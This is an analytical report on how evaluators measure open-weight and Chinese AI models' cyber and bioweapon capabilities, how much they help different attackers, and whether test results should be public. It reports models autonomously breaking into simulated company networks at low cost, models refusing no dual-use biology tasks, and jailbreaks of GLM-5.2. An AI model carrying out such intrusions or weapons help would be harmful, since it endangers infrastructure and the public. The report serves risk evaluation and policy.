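Kimi K3 earned all its marks on the lower steps of the ladder, such as making the engine crash. The top step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 reached it on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models reached it on an average of 20. To someone who wants a working exploit, that difference matters more than the one between 32% and 76%.

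On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models had done so in six and seven of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. One success in ten is enough for that conclusion because an attacker can try again. But "The Last Ones" is easier than a real network because it contains a deliberate path for the attacker, has no active defenders, and imposes no penalty for setting off alarms.

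The institutes called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot had not yet published the model's weights, and the institutes ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The model's position on CAISI's cyber scale is based on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models.

The assessment uses both framings. It compares Kimi K3 with "the most recent frontier cyber-capable models" in the exploit results, without naming a country, and with American models in the network results. NIST, part of the Commerce Department, published the assessment with a CAISI chart of American and PRC models over time. UK AISI had announced that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as GLM-5.2, as a candidate for the most capable open-weight model, and it returned to that comparison in December.

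Reporters mostly focused on the comparison between countries. Shen (2026) wrote in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the findings challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. Kimi K3's lag behind US models supports this, but its absolute ability gives defenders a reason to worry more, because a model that anyone could soon download had broken into a simulated company network without help.

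The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much better at general work than at hacking. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable to improve Kimi K3. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a developer that copied Claude's answers would get very few examples of advanced hacking. If this is right, part of the gap comes from American safeguards, and a developer in any country that copied Claude would fall behind in the same way. But the distillation is only alleged, and a company that had put less effort into hacking ability would show the same pattern.

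### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a lag that held

Moonshot introduced the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October. The company said it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reported that the new model matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new ranges with stronger defenses. No open-weight model had reached that level before.

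*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) compares the two models on three cyber ranges. The first, Doing Life, is a small company network with real-time antivirus on every machine and a 23-step path for the attacker. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed it in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. In a harder version, the model starts outside the network with no password, and the machines have been patched. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed this version in one of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 got no further than step 21. The third range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate path, and both models failed in all twelve of their attempts.

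These samples are small. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed three or more times in ten about a third of the time, so the results don't show that Kimi K3.1 Pro is better than Mythos 5. Twelve failures don't prove inability either, since a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail twelve times in a row more than a quarter of the time. UK AISI also didn't test exploit development, the task on which Kimi K3 did worst. Moonshot may have reduced that ability specifically, or the reduction may have been slight.

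Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards disabled, so the comparison measures the two models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. A successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. At three successes in ten on the first range, an attacker would pay about $140 per success if failed runs cost the same, which is low enough that the expense would deter almost nobody.

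The model came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, or nearly five counting to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights. UK AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" but that openly available models had become better at hacking. Mythos 5 followed the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring, and an open-weight model caught up with it four or five months later. Tracking only the lag would have missed this rise in ability, because the lag barely changed between July and December.

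### Two causes that move together

The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, senior fellow Chris McGuire calls Kimi K3 likely the most capable Chinese model and also the best open-weight one. Claude is American and closed, so it differs from Kimi K3 in both country and openness. These two differences are confounded, which means that comparing the models can't show how much each difference contributes to any gap between them.

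A gap between open and closed models is easily confused with a gap between countries. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Tom's Hardware presented this as a gap between China and the United States in its headline about the report, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, put Chinese models potentially only three to six months behind. These figures are compatible because they largely describe the same few models.

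An American open-weight model near the frontier would help to separate the two causes, and Amazon released one, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared it with Kimi K3.1 Pro on an index of general capability from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available closed model with at least the same score. On 3 December the figures were:

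| | Closed | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| American | Claude Fable 5.2: 368 points, the leader | Amazon Ergo: 323 points, 177 days behind |
| Chinese | No figure | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 337 points, 93 days behind |

On this index, the gap between open and closed models within the United States was larger than the gap between the leading American and Chinese models. Ergo was about three months behind its Chinese counterpart and about six months behind Claude Fable 5.2. Since Ergo and Claude Fable 5.2 are both American, nationality alone does not explain the lag.

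The 177-day gap does not reliably measure how far openness sets a model back. If openness and nationality each had a fixed effect, openness would add 177 days to a model's lag, and being Chinese would subtract 84, the difference between Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed Chinese model would then be 84 days ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, but no such model was on the market.

The more likely explanation is that companies choose what to publish. The American companies with the strongest models keep them closed, while Moonshot publishes its best. Ergo's score partly reflects Amazon's position among American developers, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic or OpenAI could release. By Raschka's method, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model, was 71 days behind the closed frontier when it was published in 2024, compared with 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 a few months later.

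Publishing the weights also doesn't change what a model can do. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported at the time that only Moonshot served the model for its first week and a half, when it was in effect a closed Chinese model. Moonshot made it an open model by publishing the weights on 4 November, which changed who could run it and whether anyone could still monitor or withdraw it.

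Institutes could separate the causes better by running three comparisons on the same hacking tasks. The first would test Ergo against Kimi K3.1 Pro, which holds openness constant. The second would hold country and developer constant by testing a single company's best closed and open models against each other, as was possible with GPT-5 and gpt-oss in 2025. The third would fill the empty cell in the table by testing closed Chinese models. It is the most awkward because the institute would probably have to use the developer's own service and let the developer see the questions. Raschka's figures can't replace any of these tests because his index measures general ability.

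Which gap matters for weapons risk depends on who might misuse the model. A criminal or terrorist group can use any model that is free to download, so the relevant gap is between open and closed models, and it doesn't matter whether Amazon or Moonshot closes it. The Chinese government can use Chinese models whether or not they are public, every American open-weight model, and any closed model it steals or gains access to. The gap between countries is therefore closer to an upper limit on how far behind the Chinese government is, and even that assumes Chinese developers aren't holding back something better.

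The two lags can also change independently. If an American company published the weights of a frontier model, CAISI's chart would still show the United States ahead by the same margin, but the lag between open and closed models would fall to zero, and anyone could download the model, including the Chinese military. If the Chinese government stopped its companies from publishing their weights, the lag between open and closed models would probably grow, although Chinese capabilities would not change.

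### Why a cyber lag is no guide to biology

UK AISI warned in July that its results covered only cyber and could not support inferences about other capabilities. The lag between open and closed models differs by subject. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in general capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

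Individual models can diverge much more. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, according to Franzen. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed on Zero Energy, the hardest of UK AISI's new ranges, while Kimi K3.1 Pro never succeeded. Judging danger by the general ranking would have put the two models in the wrong order.

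GLM-5.2's results show that it would be misleading to infer a model's lag in science from its lag in hacking. CAISI measured its score at 91.4% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, slightly above Opus 4.8, a generally stronger model. On ExploitBench, it scored little more than half as high as Opus 4.8. Judged by GPQA alone, GLM-5.2 did not lag behind Opus 4.8, but GPQA scores are now bunched so close to the top that the test can no longer separate good models from better ones.

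According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI separately tested GLM-5.2 and found that it was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. The lack of refusals is consistent with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do. But SaferAI's result is from one group testing one model, which is too little to establish a trend.

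Even if the lag were the same in biology, defenders could do less with it. Five months is enough to patch a browser and install the update on most machines, but very little time to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. To measure the lag in biology, an institute would have to give older closed models and new open-weight models the same tasks from a weapons pathway, with refusals removed. It could reasonably start with UK AISI's ten-point scale for laboratory protocols.

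## Whose weapons work should count: novices, experts or state programs

If an institute gave old and new models the same biology tasks, it could measure how far one trails another, but not how much either helps anyone, because that depends on who is using the model. A laboratory protocol that scores 8 out of 10 may be useless to someone who has never held a pipette, but exactly what a trained biologist from a neighboring field was missing. It may add nothing for a state laboratory that wrote a better one years ago.

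The formula for added harm is Σᵢ aᵢ × (qᵢ − pᵢ) × hᵢ, where aᵢ is the number of attempts by group i, qᵢ and pᵢ are its chances of success with and without the model, and hᵢ is the harm from one success. The uplift is qᵢ − pᵢ. Both chances depend on the group, so an evaluator who reports "the uplift" of a model has chosen a type of user, even if only by recruiting students because they were available. Adversary-centered testing puts most of the weight on the terms for a few states. Actor-neutral testing either adds up the terms for all groups or, more often in practice, tests at one skill level and leaves out the rest.

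### Two models and three kinds of attacker

The choice of whose work to count can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices make 1,000 attempts at a weapon, specialists make 20, and a state program makes one. Model A helps everyone a little. Model B doesn't help novices but does help people who already know the field.

| | Attempts | Success without a model | With A | With B | Extra successes from A | Extra successes from B |
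|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 4.00 | 0 |
| Specialists | 20 | 10% | 12% | 20% | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| State program | 1 | 80% | 81% | 95% | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Total | | | | | 4.41 | 2.15 |

If every success does the same harm, A is about twice as dangerous as B. If the state's success does 100 times as much harm as anyone else's, the totals become 5.4 for A and 17 for B, so B is about three times as dangerous. B becomes more dangerous than A once a state's success does more than roughly 17 times as much harm as a novice's or a specialist's.

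Even with correct measurements, an institute that tested only novices would find that B gives no uplift, while one that cared only about the state would rank B fifteen times worse than A and ignore the four extra successes by novices.

The ranking also depends on the number of attempts. With fewer than about 435 attempts by novices, B is worse even when every success does equal harm. Nobody has a good estimate of how many novices would try, and a model could raise that number by making the project look feasible.

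Some of these effects would be very hard to detect. A randomized trial would need about 2,900 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the novices' rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. It would need over 70 state weapons programs in each group to have the same chance of detecting the state program's rise from 80% to 95%, and there aren't that many in the world.

### Novices at the bench

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public trial of novices in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none of whom had more than two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally filter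 such requests.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With numbers this small, the true ratio between the groups could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 27% and 12%. So few people finished that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the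 odds, and its result therefore doesn't show that the models were useless.

The other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks. On growing cells, 68.8% of that group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the main result, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

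This is much less than the 4.7-fold rise in the odds that UK AISI found for non-experts writing a protocol. A ratio of odds isn't quite comparable to a ratio of probabilities, but most of the gap is probably due to the difference between writing a protocol and carrying it out. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a novice has little means of noticing such errors. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The people with models thought less of them at the end than in the second week, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

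The evidence on whether heavier use helps is mixed. In the Boston trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. UK AISI reports that in its internal laboratory studies, people who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has published few details of those studies, so the difference could come from the tasks, the models or the people. People who were already doing well may also have had more to ask about.

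In the invented example, model A makes novices five times as likely to succeed, which is well above anything the Boston trial supports for a single task. If A made them 2.62 times as likely, the top of the trial's range, it would add about 2.0 successes in total, slightly fewer than B. At the central estimate of 1.4 times, A would add only about 0.8, and B would be the worse model even if a state's success did no more harm than anyone else's.

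The gain over a whole project could be larger, though, because a real project has many steps. If an AI model made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be more than five times as likely to succeed. The trial showed no sign of such compounding, since the estimated gain from the same statistical model was 1.32 for the three core tasks together. But the trial did not cover acquiring materials or setting up a laboratory, where an AI model might help either more or less than with the core tasks.

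Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Two-fifths of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work, although by then the best models could interpret such pictures well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of two funders with a seat on the study's advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

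Other trials have focused on people with little skill too. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Staff tried to make bacteria produce a harmless marker molecule, using either a reasoning model or the internet alone. None had worked in a biology laboratory before, although Los Alamos presumably employs scientists who could have stood in for a state program.

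For cyberattacks, the British institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial with 157 participants that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. It studied lower-skilled attackers because little was known about how much AI helps people who aren't expert hackers. In biology, less is known about how much AI helps more skilled people.

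### Experts, and the comparison nobody has run at the bench

UK AISI's latest chemistry and biology results came out on 18 December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). They cover models released up to October 2025, so today's models probably do better.

The institute gave models and specialists more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject. In chemistry, where specialists average 48%, the models had only recently caught up. They were further ahead on troubleshooting questions, about why an experiment went wrong and what to do next. In biology, specialists average 44% on these questions, while the best models scored about 83%, almost 90% higher. By mid-2025, models also outperformed specialists at answering a beginner's questions about photographs of laboratory work.

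These results compare models with experts, but a model's own score can't show how much it would help an expert. Suppose a biologist who would solve 44% of such problems alone can consult a model that solves 83%. If she accepts every answer, her score rises by almost 40 percentage points. But if she would have solved a problem by the end of the week anyway, by asking a colleague or repeating the experiment, the model saves her only a few days. She may also reject a correct answer because it contradicts her training.

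Speed may matter more to an expert than the chance of success. The institute found that a model could write a detailed protocol in seconds, while an expert would need several hours, and that AI agents might shorten one kind of computer-based design work from weeks to days. Someone who works faster can try more often, which would increase the number of attempts, aᵢ. A trial that counted only successes in a fixed number of attempts would miss that part of the benefit.

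The same design work suggests how a model could help experts more than novices. The models found the information they needed but struggled to put a complete design together. A specialist could finish the design from there, but a novice could not. Model B in the example follows this pattern, though nobody has shown that it holds in practice.

Developers have run written exercises in which biologists with doctorates planned a project with and without a model. There seems to be no public trial in which such biologists did the laboratory work. UK AISI says it expects to measure how much models help a range of users with complex scientific tasks, which could fill part of this gap.

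### What is known about Chinese models and biology

All the models in the Boston trial came from American companies. The public evidence on Chinese models consists of tests without human participants, and two of these tests illustrate how weak such results are as evidence about uplift.

In its test of GLM-5.2's biology safeguards, CAISI graded compliance and detail but not accuracy. It used a grading model to judge whether each answer complied fully and counted relevant keywords, which a wrong answer can also contain. GLM-5.2 complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

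The American models had their public filters on and GLM-5.2 had none, so the result doesn't show how the companies' refusal training compares. GLM-5.2's general science is usually sound. It scored 74.5% on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems in physics, chemistry and biology, compared with 79.0% for GPT-5.5. But that score doesn't establish that its answers to the sensitive questions were correct.

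A specialist may also spot an error in an answer and keep the useful part, while a novice may lose weeks to the same error, as some of the Boston participants probably did. The same rate of compliance could therefore mean substantial help for a specialist and wasted time for a novice.

The other result is the virology score that Remler cites, 38.6% for DeepSeek-R1 against 22.6% for the average virologist. This score did measure accuracy, but the average virologist is a poor proxy for a state, which can have many virologists work together.

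If two virologists each have an independent 22.6% chance of knowing an answer, the chance that at least one of them knows it is

1 − (1 − 0.226)² ≈ 40%

which is slightly better than R1. With ten virologists, it would be 92%. Real colleagues share many of the same gaps, and they have to recognize which of them is right, so these figures flatter the team. Still, the calculation shows how quickly a model's advantage over one expert can disappear when it is up against a department. For a lone specialist working in secret, who can't ask anyone, 38.6% could be a real improvement.

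R1 is long out of date, and the newer Chinese models that have done well on hacking tests have no comparable public record in biology.

### State programs

No public study appears to have measured how much an AI model helps a state's biological, chemical or nuclear weapons program. The closest public evidence is indirect. Procurement records and patents show the Chinese military adopting AI models, and Anthropic's report of an automated hacking campaign shows a likely Chinese group using one. Neither source includes a comparison group, so they don't show what the same people would have achieved without AI.

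Part of the difficulty is that pᵢ is secret. States conceal what their weapons programs can do, and other governments classify their estimates of those programs. If analysts know only that a program's chance of success is between 60% and 95%, they can't detect a change of five percentage points.

Researchers also couldn't run a trial that randomly assigned real weapons programs to work with or without a model. Even if a government volunteered, helping its program would be a crime in many countries. Researchers could recruit a friendly government's scientists for harmless tasks, but this might reveal what those scientists can't do, so the government would have good reason to keep the results secret.

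Measuring uplift as the increase in an actor's chance of success also puts a ceiling on it. An actor with an 80% chance of success can't gain more than 20 percentage points, while a novice who starts at 0.1% can gain almost 100. A state's uplift will therefore look small however good the model is. This is partly appropriate, since a program that already has experts needs less help. But the measure misses two kinds of help that would matter a great deal to the state's neighbors. A model might let a program finish in six years instead of ten, which counts as no uplift if the program would have succeeded eventually. It might also help create a new kind of weapon, which even a major state would have a low chance of building at first.

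A state can also do more with a model than a tester would. For example, it could train an open-weight model on its secret data, and an estimate of qᵢ based on the public version's score would then be too low.

The problem is worst for nuclear weapons, which only states have built. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets measurable thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber capabilities but puts nuclear and radiological capabilities in a separate group for further research. If a model showed such a capability, OpenAI would strengthen its safeguards, and would consult the US government in doing so because classified information is difficult to handle.

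The classified testing program that Remler proposes for the Department of Energy would address the secrecy problem, but testing models by themselves would again measure only their capability. To measure uplift, the department would have to compare its own scientists' work with and without the models.

People who favor adversary-centered testing can fairly say that the danger may be large despite the lack of public evidence. In the invented example, a single state program accounts for 15 of the 17 units of harm from model B, but that result comes almost entirely from the assumption that the program's success does 100 times as much harm. Until uplift to states is measured, anyone can make the estimated harm from states as large or as small as they like by choosing the other numbers.

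### Thresholds that sort actors by resources

AI developers have tried a middle course in their safety policies, which describe the feared user by skill, money or staff but not by nationality.

Anthropic once used the phrase closest to this dispute. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop CBRN weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). The phrase covered governments without naming any, and left out the major powers.

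The phrase is no longer in the weapons thresholds of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July. The lower threshold now concerns people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one concerns a "well-resourced team" and new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A footnote gives the example of a program with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading universities. A small government, a terrorist organization or a rich cult could fit that description.

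A model crosses the higher threshold if it lets such a team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. This gives a reason besides diplomacy for leaving out the major powers, since they can already hire those specialists and so gain least from a substitute. A novice may also gain little, because he has no team to carry out the advice. If this is right, uplift is greatest among groups that have money and competent staff but lack a particular expert.

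Another part of the policy does cover state-backed users. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can do the work of whole research teams in fields such as weapons development, developers show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. But the company's tests for this threshold currently cover only research on AI itself.

OpenAI bases its risk levels for biology and chemistry on the skill of the user. A model is rated High if it gives meaningful help with known threats to a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. It is rated Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the work without human intervention. For cyberattacks, the level depends instead on how well defended a system the model can break into. OpenAI was still using these levels in 2026, when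 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, as High.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, takes a third approach. Its two CBRN levels both concern low- to medium-resourced actors and differ in how much harm those actors could do, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

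| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; known weapons | A well-resourced team; new weapons |
| OpenAI | Novices; known threats | Experts; new threats |
| Google | Low- to medium-resourced actors; significant harm | The same actors; severe harm |

An evaluator can recruit people who match most of these descriptions, which is a considerable advantage over "a foreign adversary".

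Profiles based on staff and budget would also need to include secrecy and legal protection. A government laboratory with ten scientists and $5 million can order supplies openly, take its time and count on police protection, while a terrorist cell with the same staff and budget has to hide. The two would probably have very different chances of success, with or without a model. None of the three companies' biological thresholds singles out a major state program, so a test built on them would give evaluators little information about the actor that worries Remler most.

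The companies also have to choose what "without the model" means. OpenAI compares its High level with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic compares its higher threshold with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed date prevents small steps from adding up unnoticed. If each of five releases adds one percentage point to a novice's chances, none looks important beside its predecessor, but together they add five points to the old baseline. However, a fixed date also credits the latest model with help that earlier ones already provided, as in the gpt-oss example. A regulator needs the comparison with existing tools to decide whether to stop a release, and the comparison with the past to decide how many vaccines to stockpile.

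### A test that could settle it

To find out who gains most, an institute would have to give the same tasks to novices, specialists from neighboring fields, and experienced teams from government laboratories with the colleagues, equipment and time that a state program would have. The tasks would be harmless stand-ins for steps in a weapons project, and some should have no published solution, so that even the best participants have room to improve.

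The institute would randomly assign people of each kind to one of three sets of tools. The first would include internet access and the open-weight models already in circulation. The second would add a leading American model with its safeguards off, and the third a new Chinese open-weight model with its refusals removed. The researchers would record how far each participant got and how long it took, as well as who finished, because Hong and colleagues' experience suggests that too few people may finish to analyze completions alone.

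Such a trial would be expensive. It would need about 200 specialists for each set of tools to detect a rise in their success rate from 10% to 20%. Measuring progress and time would reduce that number, but the result for the government teams would still be rough, because no country has many such teams to spare. Those teams would also only resemble a foreign program.

Even a rough result could change minds if both sides agreed beforehand on how to interpret it. If the government teams gained about as much as the novices, testing only novices would miss what may be the larger danger, and state programs should be tested for separately. If the teams gained almost nothing while novices gained a lot, the novice would be the right user to test for. If the specialists gained most, the developers' resource thresholds would target roughly the right people. And if the American and Chinese models helped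 the same people equally, officials could not use a developer's nationality to predict uplift.

Intelligence agencies and weapons experts would still have to estimate the number of attempts and the harm from each success. But the institute could tell them how precise their estimates need to be by calculating the point at which the ranking of two models changes. In the invented example, officials would only have to agree on whether a state's weapon would do more than 17 times as much harm.

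## Should the results be public, and can rival states share them?

An institute that had measured how much a model helps novices, specialists and government teams would have to decide who may see the results. Officials focused on a rival state worry about what it could learn from the results, while officials who see the danger as shared by everyone worry more about people who can't prepare for dangers they haven't been told about.

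A rival can learn that a capability is possible even from a result published without technical detail. Suppose a foreign agency is considering a $10 million project to build an AI system that breaks into a certain kind of industrial controller. Success would be worth $30 million to the agency, but it thinks the project has only a 20% chance of working. The expected return is $6 million, less than the project would cost, so the agency doesn't start. Then an American institute reports that an American model can already do this. If the agency is confident that it can do the same, the expected return rises to nearly $30 million.

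A report of failure can also help the agency by saving it from spending money on a dead end. If a government published only reassuring results, its silence about a model would suggest that the model had done something alarming. To keep the alarming results secret, officials therefore have to withhold many harmless ones too.

One argument for sharing test results is that defenders need them. The people who repair software, run hospitals or stockpile vaccines mostly work outside the testing institutes, and many live in other countries. Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in a test. Secrecy carries security risks too. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that collecting sensitive details about models and cyber threats in federal systems could make those systems a target.

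Neither framing leads to a single policy. Warning Americans about Chinese models requires publishing the warning. Those who fear terrorists of any nationality still have to keep the details of a weapons test from them, which is why the Canadian institute recommends sharing such datasets only with vetted recipients. In practice, the two sides disagree about who should receive which parts of a result.

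### A classified benchmark

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". NIST has only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI.

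The agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". The next sentence lets the NSA director make "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, takes this to mean the director decides when sharing is appropriate. The wording allows that reading, but "determination" more naturally refers to whether a model is past the threshold. In that case, the order doesn't specify who decides about sharing. On either reading, the order gives the public no right to see the assessments.

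The order also called for a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development meets the definition, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The government and the developer then choose those partners together to protect critical infrastructure. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

The order's process is secret and its result is classified, but the test is mostly actor-neutral. The order mentions adversaries once, as possible thieves of American technology, and a separate section tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting criminals who use AI to break into computers. The benchmark applies to any model with strong cyber capabilities.

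The order also provides a way to help defenders without publishing scores. A new clearinghouse, run with companies that volunteer, is meant to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches. A hospital can install a patch without knowing which model found the flaw. But this works only for flaws that can be patched, and the order sets up nothing comparable for biological or chemical weapons.

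The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalized the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the records under the Freedom of Information Act. The government sent it 132 pages, which revealed very little (Marcus 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The government later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement reached that September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

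There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. The case for keeping the rules secret is weaker. A rival might learn from a published threshold what the NSA considers dangerous, or a developer might be tempted to stop just short of it. But if the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether two companies got the same treatment. The stakes for a company can be high. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on strengthening the order, objects to relying on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

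### The halt in publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing anonymous sources, that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story, saying that the pause would last while agencies implemented the order and that CAISI would keep testing internally. Officials were increasingly concerned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Some people in the administration thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, so the halt may have been partly a contest over who controls testing.

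Budd objected on 26 June in a letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Budd (2026) argued that open findings help other researchers and asked the administration to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together.

Budd's main example of CAISI's value was its work on Chinese models. He praised CAISI for publicly comparing them with American ones, and for exposing flaws in DeepSeek's models so that businesses could avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The title of his press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), goes on to mention America's competitive edge. This adversary-centered argument for openness is reasonable, because a classified warning about DeepSeek would never reach most of the companies considering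 it. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

CAISI soon resumed publishing, at least about Chinese models. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, three weeks after Budd's letter, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out six days later. CAISI published a third, on the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, on 17 September, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. The timing is consistent with Budd's letter having had some effect, but no public evidence confirms that it did.

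In November the Associated Press reported that the center "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That is too broad, because the GLM-5.3 assessment had appeared less than two months before. According to the same story, members of Congress began asking in August why the center no longer published reports on how safely "certain AI systems" were performing. This narrower claim fits the record better.

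### A lasting asymmetry

NIST's list of CAISI news, as it stood on 6 December 2026, includes no evaluation devoted to an American model since the halt. An evaluation could be missing from the list, which also omits the agreements with developers that NIST announced in May. A developer can also describe CAISI's tests in its own report on a model. Still, a full evaluation of a well-known American model would have been hard to miss.

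The asymmetry is older than the halt, although the June instruction may have prevented a change in practice. Since it was renamed in June 2025, CAISI has published at least six evaluations of particular developers' models, covering DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai twice each. The latest listed evaluation of an American model is a joint test with UK AISI, which the two institutes ran before the model's release in late 2024.

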